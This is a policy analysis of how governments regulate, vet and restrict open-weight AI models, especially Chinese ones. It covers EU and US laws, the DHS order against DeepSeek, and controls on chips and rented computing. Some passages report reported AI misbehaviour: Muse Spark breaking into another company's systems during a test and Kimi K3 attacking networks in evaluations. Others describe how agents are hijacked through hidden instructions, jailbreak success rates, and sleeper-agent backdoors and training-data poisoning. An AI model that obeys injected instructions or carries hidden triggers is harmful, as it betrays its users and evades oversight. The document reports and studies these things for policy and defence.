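Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because Moonshot's licence requires large hosts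 to reach a separate agreement with the company.

The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", meaning it is so capable that harm could spread widely through the Union. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose this risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

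The provider of a systemic-risk model has to test it (including with adversarial attacks), reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft still matters before the weights are published, but makes little sense once anyone can download them. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, though this does not affect copies already downloaded.

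### California, New York and Illinois

California's law has applied since January 2026. The text that Counsel Stack reproduces defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A developer is "large" if its group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

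Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it deploys the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so these duties also apply to open releases.

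New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it uses nearly the same thresholds as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law lets the state block a release.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, and Congress may replace all three. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would turn the state rules into federal ones. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI bill might reach a vote in December.

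The bill would require the very largest developers to undergo reviews by licensed outside organisations. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The voluntary federal review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that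 the order rules out any mandatory licence.

Officials showed the detailed framework to a few companies on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. It also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

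The exclusion spares open developers a delay but may also hurt them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some of these developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. She also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point, because officials who ask a company to volunteer can also threaten it with export controls.

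### The export rule of January 2025

The United States came closest to licensing weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department published a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with exceptions for close allies. The rule exempted all published weights because the department judged that the benefits of open release then outweighed the risks.

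The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would smuggle out a model worse than one they could download for free. Each improvement in open models, including Chinese ones, would therefore have exempted more closed models. A company could also have avoided the licence by publishing a model's weights, although this would have given them to everyone the rule was meant to exclude.

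On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule, which also limited exports of chips, would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The licence requirement for weights was therefore never tested in practice.

### A foreign start-up's model

Suppose a start-up outside the EU and the United States trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as the largest known Chinese training runs used. The start-up has annual revenue of $30 million, spends far less than $1 billion on AI, and publishes the model's weights under a free licence.

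| Law | Relevant test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Applies, with the systemic-risk duties |
| California | More than 10^26 FLOP | Does not apply |
| New York | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Does not apply |
| US voluntary review | Closed models only | Does not apply |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending for the "large" tier | "Large" duties do not apply |
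| Export rule of 2025, had it survived | Closed American weights above 10^26 FLOP | Does not apply |

The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's Democratic sponsor. The start-up would also have to check the compute and revenue tests in Illinois's law, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude it there too. If the start-up were Chinese, it might also have to deal with Beijing's draft export controls.

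Only the EU's law clearly applies to the model, and the Commission would struggle to enforce it. The largest possible fine, €15 million, would be around half the start-up's annual revenue. But if the company has no office, staff or bank account in the EU, the Commission cannot easily collect it. The Act also requires a foreign provider of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company prepared to ignore the fine could also ignore this requirement.

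The Commission has more influence if the start-up wants something from Europe, such as customers for its API or a European investor. It could also pressure hosts and European companies that use the model.

The start-up might try to avoid the EU's rules by forbidding use of the model there. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that then built the model into a product for the EU market would count as the model's provider. The Commission could fine that company, but the company would have to document training it had not observed.

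### Code as speech

In the United States, a developer could use the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, to challenge a rule that requires a licence to publish a model. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption programs, and it treated posting one on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued because he wanted to publish his program.

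In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, holding that source code can be expression. It found the licence an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech in advance, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to appeal to a judge. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it does not bind other judges, and the government relaxed its rules. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

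*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more favourable to regulators. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and the court upheld an order to take it down. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the government to regulate what the program did when someone ran it.

Weights are harder to classify than source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, so a judge could treat weights as a machine rather than as speech. The argument for treating them as speech is that researchers publish weights to share their results, and the weights produce text. The Supreme Court has never decided whether weights are speech.

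If courts treat weights as speech, a rule is more likely to survive a legal challenge when it covers a specific dangerous function, sets a published standard, and gives officials a short deadline and the developer a quick appeal. A licence that officials can refuse for any reason would be the most likely to be struck down. Transparency duties could also be struck down, since courts sometimes reject laws that force companies to speak.

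Under a 2020 Supreme Court ruling on foreign organisations, a foreign company publishing from abroad has no First Amendment rights of its own. Americans, however, have a right to receive foreign publications. The court established this in 1965, when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver their communist mail. An American researcher could use that precedent to challenge a ban on downloading Kimi K3.

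### The July letter and equal tests

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced K3, American officials were discussing limits on Chinese models. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose a ban. Two days later, 25 mostly larger companies published the letter reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic did not.

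The letter concedes that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that network defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits most software, but an open model's harms may become evident only after it is published.

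Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. It wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, which is whether a model does what its developer intends. Anthropic doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years.

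Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from strict rules for open ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* accuses the company of seeking an indirect way to eliminate its main open competitors, because Anthropic also wants action against Chinese distillation. The article still supports Anthropic's proposal for equal tests and would require any model sold in the United States to pass them.

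The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The letter supports rigorous evaluation, and OpenAI signed it less than two months after calling for mandatory tests. The camps have yet to agree on what should happen when an open model fails a test.

Meta's case shows why a complete exemption for open models is hard to defend. MacCarthy points out that Meta's closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company's systems during a test. Under the voluntary framework as reported, Meta would exempt the newer Muse Spark 1.2 from review by publishing its weights, as it has promised to do.

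But treating open and closed models equally should mean setting the same limit on harm for both, even though the tests differ. Testers should examine a closed model with its filters and account checks in place, and put an open one through worst-case testing. The same model might then pass if it is offered as a service but fail if it is released for download. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. They can, but the provider has a chance to notice and stop them.

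A legislature could also reward safe releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting closed laboratories' cooperation on security from antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent tests. This would not restrain a developer that does not want the protection, but it could give companies an alternative to Chinese models.

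### How rules fail

Companies have an incentive to stay just below a threshold. A developer could train with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or leave the last part of the training to another firm. California counts revenue across a whole group and adds later training to the compute total, which makes both methods harder within one company. In the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A firm could therefore use about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to improve the attack skills of the start-up's model without reaching that limit.

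Thresholds also miss companies that aren't trying to avoid them. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027, and the new model would fall outside California's law. The strongest Chinese open models probably fall outside it already. Revenue tests lag too. Moonshot's sales were running at only $300 million a year in June 2026, so its 2025 revenue, which would be the figure that counts for K3, was almost certainly less than $500 million.

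Legislators can avoid some of this by using compute only to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which duties apply. They still need to define danger carefully. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons that is "not otherwise publicly available". On a literal reading, once one open model offers such help, the same help from later models may no longer count.

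Developers can also publish from abroad. A strict American law would not have stopped Moonshot, and it might persuade an American start-up to train and publish elsewhere. This is a reason to keep the duties light for models that pass and to apply them to hosts as well, but no domestic rule fully solves the problem.

Rules can end up binding mainly the companies willing to comply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot shut down copies held by others, so the bill would effectively ban publishing weights unless Congress exempts them. American developers would have to obey it, but their customers could still download K3.

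The export-control order against Anthropic in June had a similar effect. It restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by nationality. Anthropic could not enforce that restriction across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to The Next Web, Anthropic objected that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the ability that worried the government. If that is true, the order took the two models away from paying customers without removing the ability from the market.

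## Vetting, restricting or replacing models from abroad

A government that cannot stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing a model can still influence how its own ministries and companies use it. It can test the model, restrict its use, or help domestic developers build a substitute. It first has to know how people are using the model, because the same weights carry different risks in a Chinese app than on an offline computer.

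### Four ways of using a Chinese model

| How people use the model | Where their prompts go | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer's servers, which for DeepSeek are in China | The answers and the app's behaviour, but not what happens to the data |
| A domestic host that runs the weights | The host's servers | The host's contract and security, and sometimes its copy of the weights |
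| The weights on the user's own machines | Nowhere, unless other software sends them | The files, the network traffic and the answers |
| A domestic product built on the weights | The seller's servers, or those of whoever runs the model for the seller | Mostly what the seller agrees to disclose |

Most fears about data concern the app rather than the model's weights. When the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies, it objected that the company collects personal information when people open accounts, may track their devices, and keeps its servers in a country whose government has extensive access to private infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). None of this applies to a hospital that runs DeepSeek's weights itself, because the hospital has no DeepSeek account and the weights alone cannot open a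 network connection.

Even security professionals can blur this distinction. In Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026), Seemant Sehgal, head of the security firm BreachLock, warns that a commercial product built on DeepSeek's technology would send its users' queries through "the same infrastructure". That is true if the product calls DeepSeek's API, but not if the seller runs downloaded weights.

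Running the weights privately still carries some risk. Weight files in older formats can contain code that runs when someone loads them. The American delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it accepts only secure file formats, checks each file's fingerprint and treats any action the model proposes as untrusted (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). A model acting as an agent with access to email and the internet can also leak data, either by mistake or because of an attack.

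### Products that hide their origin

A buyer has the least information about a domestic product built on foreign weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, for example, had an undisclosed DeepSeek base, which its configuration files revealed. These short text files specify what kind of network the software should build before it loads the weights. Anyone could read them because Rakuten had published the model. If Rakuten had only sold access through an API, its customers could not have inspected these files.

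A company could try to hide a model's origin by renaming the design in the configuration file. An investigator could then compare the model's weights with those of the suspected original, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, while separately trained models have very different weights. But this also requires a copy of the model's weights.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, had built its flagship model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*), and guests would have no way of knowing this.

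Officials could require sellers to name the base model of each product and say who runs it. Just Security lists disclosure requirements among the measures that US officials considered after Kimi K3. Disclosure would cost little and help buyers decide what to test. It would work less well when a seller bought the model from another firm and never asked what it was based on.

### Political censorship

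Chinese developers have to satisfy their government's rules on political content, which measurably affects their models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%.

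Slanted answers are harder for users to notice than refusals. CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found they gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

Someone with the weights can remove much of this censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, and reported that the new version answered them and reasoned no worse than the original. More recently the San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, to see whether it would inherit the censorship. Asked about camps for Uyghurs, one of DeepSeek's models replied that there was no evidence the camps existed. CTGT's model replied that the Chinese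 state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

CTGT's result is encouraging but narrow. The company built its model for financial calculations, so the training data may have contained little about politics. Earlier research found that a model passes on hidden traits mainly to student models that share its base model. A company that fine-tunes DeepSeek's own weights for customer service will therefore probably keep most of the censorship unless it deliberately removes it.

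How much this matters depends on the task. A foreign ministry should not use an uncorrected DeepSeek model to summarise news about Taiwan, but a programmer who wants to sort a spreadsheet has little reason to care.

### Resistance to misuse and hijacking

CAISI's evaluation also covered security. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the centre ran the weights on its own machines, so its findings apply to private copies as well as DeepSeek's app. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

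Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) made the DeepSeek models help with phishing, malware and other forbidden tasks in 95 to 100% of tests. The American models complied in 5 to 12%. This difference matters a great deal for a hosted service but less for downloaded weights, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals.

Hijacking is a greater concern for legitimate users. CAISI describes how an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or piece of code that an AI agent will read, so that the agent sends the attacker its user's data or runs malicious software. The most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions. A buyer also needs to know the underlying rates, because a twelvefold difference could mean 12% instead of 1%, which would be a nuisance, or 60% instead of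 5%, which would make the agent unusable.

The centre's language was less neutral than its method. It called Chinese models "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes. President Trump had also asked for the evaluation in his AI plan. But anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which limits how far politics could distort the results.

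These DeepSeek models are also old, and newer Chinese models vary. In July 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking networks in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. A buyer therefore has to test each model and each new version rather than judge them by their country of origin.

### Weaker code and hidden triggers

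In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when told that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The share of programs with serious security flaws rose from 19% without that detail to 27.2% with it. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, although it often planned the program before refusing.

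CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party's line had taught the model to associate certain words with bad behaviour in general. The 19% matters more to most programmers, since few of them mention Tibet and everyone has to check the code, though a Tibetan charity has more reason to avoid the model.

The researchers found this fault because they guessed which words to try. Someone who planted a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret signal, would choose a signal that nobody would guess. Suppose it occurs by chance in one of every million ordinary prompts. A tester who tries 100,000 random prompts will come across it with a probability of

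1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%,

and still has to notice that the answer is harmful.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built backdoored models at Anthropic for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and in some cases it taught the models to hide it better. Anthropic later found that a simple detector that reads a model's internal signals predicted almost perfectly when one of these models was about to misbehave. This is an advantage of open weights, because customers of a closed model cannot see those signals. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a detector might do worse against one that somebody else designed.

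People other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. About the same number was enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Since developers everywhere train on text from the internet, an American model could contain a backdoor that its developer doesn't know about.

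In August 2025 a letter published by Senator Young's office (2025) asked the Commerce Department to look for backdoors in Chinese open models. Semafor reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of one that steals users' data. This is only modest reassurance, because backdoors are very hard to detect. However, a Chinese company that planted a backdoor in published weights would be giving the evidence to security researchers worldwide, who could examine it for years with better tools. The company would be less likely to be caught if it put the backdoor in a closed service, which it can change at any time.

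### The order against DeepSeek

The main American restriction is Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which DHS signed on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 law on federal supply chains and published in the Federal Register on 20 October. It bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

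Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used anything covered by the order, and report anything they find within three business days. Agencies could request an exception, but only within 60 days of the signing, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a contractor that first learned of it in October could no longer ask its agency to request more time.

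The order covers even a copy of the weights on an offline government machine, but DHS mostly described the dangers of DeepSeek's own services, such as the transmission of prompts to China and serious flaws in the iPhone app. DHS also said that the models themselves might contain malware or produce biased and harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* and IBTimes UK. However, the evidence of malware described in these articles comes from research on the app.

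Suppose an American company sells the Justice Department a translation tool based on Rakuten AI 3.0 and runs it on servers in Virginia. No prompt leaves the country, but the order probably covers the tool because Rakuten built the model on DeepSeek V3. The company may not know about the DeepSeek base if it never opened the configuration file. If it replaced Rakuten's model with Kimi K3, the order would no longer apply, although K3 also comes from a Chinese company and is better at attacking networks than DeepSeek's models. It is unclear whether the order covers a model like CTGT's, which only learned from DeepSeek's answers.

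Defence agencies acted much earlier. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1's release, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices (NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*). Congress restricted its use in intelligence systems in December 2025, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*.

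The Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) and the Director of National Intelligence have since issued their own removal orders. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is broader because it covers products developed with DeepSeek's technology. A tool built on DeepSeek's weights might therefore be forbidden at the Treasury but fall outside the order for military systems, where a hidden fault could do more harm.

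### What other restrictions reach

| Measure | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an app on official devices | Data that officials would have typed into it | Downloaded weights and products built on them |
| The DHS order | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Private use, and every other Chinese developer |
| The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Defence purchases from those companies | Free downloads of their models |
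| The Entity List | American exports to a listed company | Americans' use of the company's models |
| A ban on domestic hosting | Platforms and cloud firms at home | Private copies and foreign hosts |

The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of military companies in June 2026. A Department of Defense (2026) purchasing memo tells contracting officers to treat the company as listed for nearly all purposes while it challenges the decision in court. The law behind the list only requires the department to publish the names (DLA Piper, 2026). Other laws restrict defence purchases from listed companies, but downloading Alibaba's Qwen models involves no purchase from the company.

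The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports from the United States, not imports. An American firm needs a licence to send controlled technology to a company on the list. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3. Listing Moonshot could make its next model harder to build, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading K3. Just Security calls using export controls to limit what Americans import "puzzling".

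The US government has stronger powers. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, along with updates for existing customers. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban also affected copies already installed. A similar ban would not disable downloaded models, because they work without updates. Officials have also considered declaring a national emergency to block transactions that involve Chinese models. But the emergency-powers law does not let the president block imports of information, and judges relied on that exception when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Moonshot could argue that model weights are information too.

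Foreign governments that have acted against DeepSeek have mostly restricted its app or its use on official devices. Security Magazine's *Lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on government devices* mentions bans in Australia, Italy, Taiwan and South Korea. Italy's data-protection authority imposed the ban there. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

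In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House committees present this as a warning to the United States. The attack also shows a limit of procurement bans, because extending the ministries' rule to every bank in the country would not have made it any harder.

### The arguments over a wider ban

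The House committees recommend a much wider ban, which would forbid all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would have required the government to keep a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and barred agencies from using it without special approval (MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*).

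The committees' main argument is a comparison with the Chinese telecom company Huawei. A congressional committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that a model is harder to remove than a radio on a tower, because people copy, adapt and rename it. The comparison is persuasive about the cost of waiting, since a company that has spent a year adapting Qwen to its own records will find it expensive to start again with another model. It is weaker as an argument about espionage, because a radio stays connected to a network and takes updates from its manufacturer, while an offline model does neither.

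Uren finds the committees' evidence on security "a bit handwavy". The committees say that Chinese models may have faults that ordinary tests miss, but the same is true of every model, and DoorDash's precautions would protect it just as well from a faulty American one. He thinks the larger danger is that American firms will come to depend on Chinese models because no American model is as good for the price.

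Just Security's proposal for equal tests would also let regulators withdraw a model from the market if later tests found a fault. If American companies believe Moonshot copied their models, they can complain to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods. A wide ban would deprive defenders of useful models. Under such a ban, Hugging Face could not have turned to GLM-5.2 in July when an American closed model refused to help it analyse an attack.

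Testing all models equally is the better basis for rules on private companies, because a hospital needs protection from a badly secured model wherever it comes from. Equal testing works less well for military and intelligence systems. A test can show that a model resists hijacking, but it cannot rule out a well-hidden backdoor, and a rival government has more reason than anyone to plant one. Excluding Chinese models from those systems is sensible even without proof of a backdoor, since the government can afford an alternative.

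China's commerce ministry objected to the DeepSeek order on other grounds. It called the order discriminatory, said it ignored understandings between Xi and Trump, and threatened "all necessary measures" in response, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. The ministry has a point about discrimination, since DHS named one company and published no standard that others had to meet. But China is badly placed to complain about conditions on market access, because it requires every AI model offered to its public to pass a review of political content. A published test that American models also had to pass would make Beijing's objection much weaker.

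### Building a substitute

American companies that use Chinese models told House investigators that they choose models by comparing performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones. Airbnb said closed models offered "limited flexibility", whereas it could adapt an open model as it liked. If a government bans Chinese models without offering a substitute, these companies will pay more or hide what they use.

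Governments have spent little on open models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code as well as its weights. That is about $30 million a year, while a single leading model costs hundreds of millions. The EU's OpenEuroLLM project has a budget of about €37 million. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released the Apertus models, which have open training data and up to 70 billion weights, one-fortieth as many as K3.

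These projects are useful for research and for smaller European languages. They also make vetting easier, because outsiders can search their training data for planted documents. But they were never large enough to compete with Kimi or GLM on difficult work.

Private companies have come much closer. The House committees concluded on 20 November that the United States had no open model with the price and performance that customers wanted. Amazon published Ergo the following month. The 50-person firm in the earlier example would pay about $670 a month for the same number of tokens with Ergo, compared with $2,500 with K3. However, the saving per task over Kimi K3.1 Pro was much smaller in Amazon's own test, and buyers should wait for independent results before assuming that Ergo is as good. Europe's strongest open model, Mistral's Large 4, has about as many weights as Ergo.

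Closed American models have also competed on price, with mixed success. In 2025 CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for the same results. By spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini in five of CAISI's seven comparisons, The Decoder reports. A ministry that chooses an American substitute for its price may therefore find a year later that the Chinese model is cheaper.

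A government could therefore do more by buying than by funding research. It could promise to use domestic open models in its own systems if they pass published tests, and help pay for new versions. This commitment would give developers a reason to keep releasing open models even if their other business plans changed, as Meta's did. It could go wrong if officials kept buying from a domestic supplier that had fallen behind, or if they assumed a model was domestic because the company selling it was. Cursor, an American company, built its flagship model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, so a US agency that bought it as a domestic alternative would still have been using a Chinese model.

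## Limiting chips, rented computing and distillation

A government can't recall a foreign model, but it may be able to delay the development of a new one. A developer must buy or rent many advanced chips to train a frontier model, and it can save time by training its model on a better model's answers. American companies design most of the best chips and run most of the best closed models, so the US government has some influence over access to both. It can expect a delay at most, which is useful only if someone uses the time, for example to repair software that the next model would be used to attack.

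### Chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tightened the rules a year later. BIS said the aim was to restrict both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and to more products made abroad with American technology. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, those rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

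It is hard to tell how much of China's shortage of computing power the controls caused. Chinese technology companies also spend far less on AI than American ones, so part of the gap would probably exist anyway.

Trade figures are better evidence of the controls' effect. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of America's best AI chips as the controls tightened, and attributes this largely to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. Those customers would hardly have gone abroad for computing power if they could have bought the chips at home. The controls therefore made chips harder to get, but did not stop them from using the chips in data centres abroad.

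Commentators draw different conclusions about the controls from China's progress. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the controls may give the United States time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, since Chinese companies have kept releasing better models. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that this progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models. Neither side can show what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted.

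### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The October 2023 rules forbade unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but left unclear whether this covered a data centre that rented computing power to such an entity. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

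On 16 November 2026, BIS posted *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule to close this loophole. It took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit.

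The limit applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers computing used to train models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so they cannot avoid it by having someone else do the training.

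The threshold is low enough to matter for training. At 16 bits per number, 12 million TPP amounts to 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, repeating one of the largest known Chinese training runs would take

2 × 10^25 ÷ (2.5 × 10^17) = 8 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the time, but that is still too slow for a company that wants to keep up.

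To enforce the limit, BIS makes suppliers check their customers' customers. A chip seller has to obtain the data centre's identity checks on its customers, including whether a Chinese company indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

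The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

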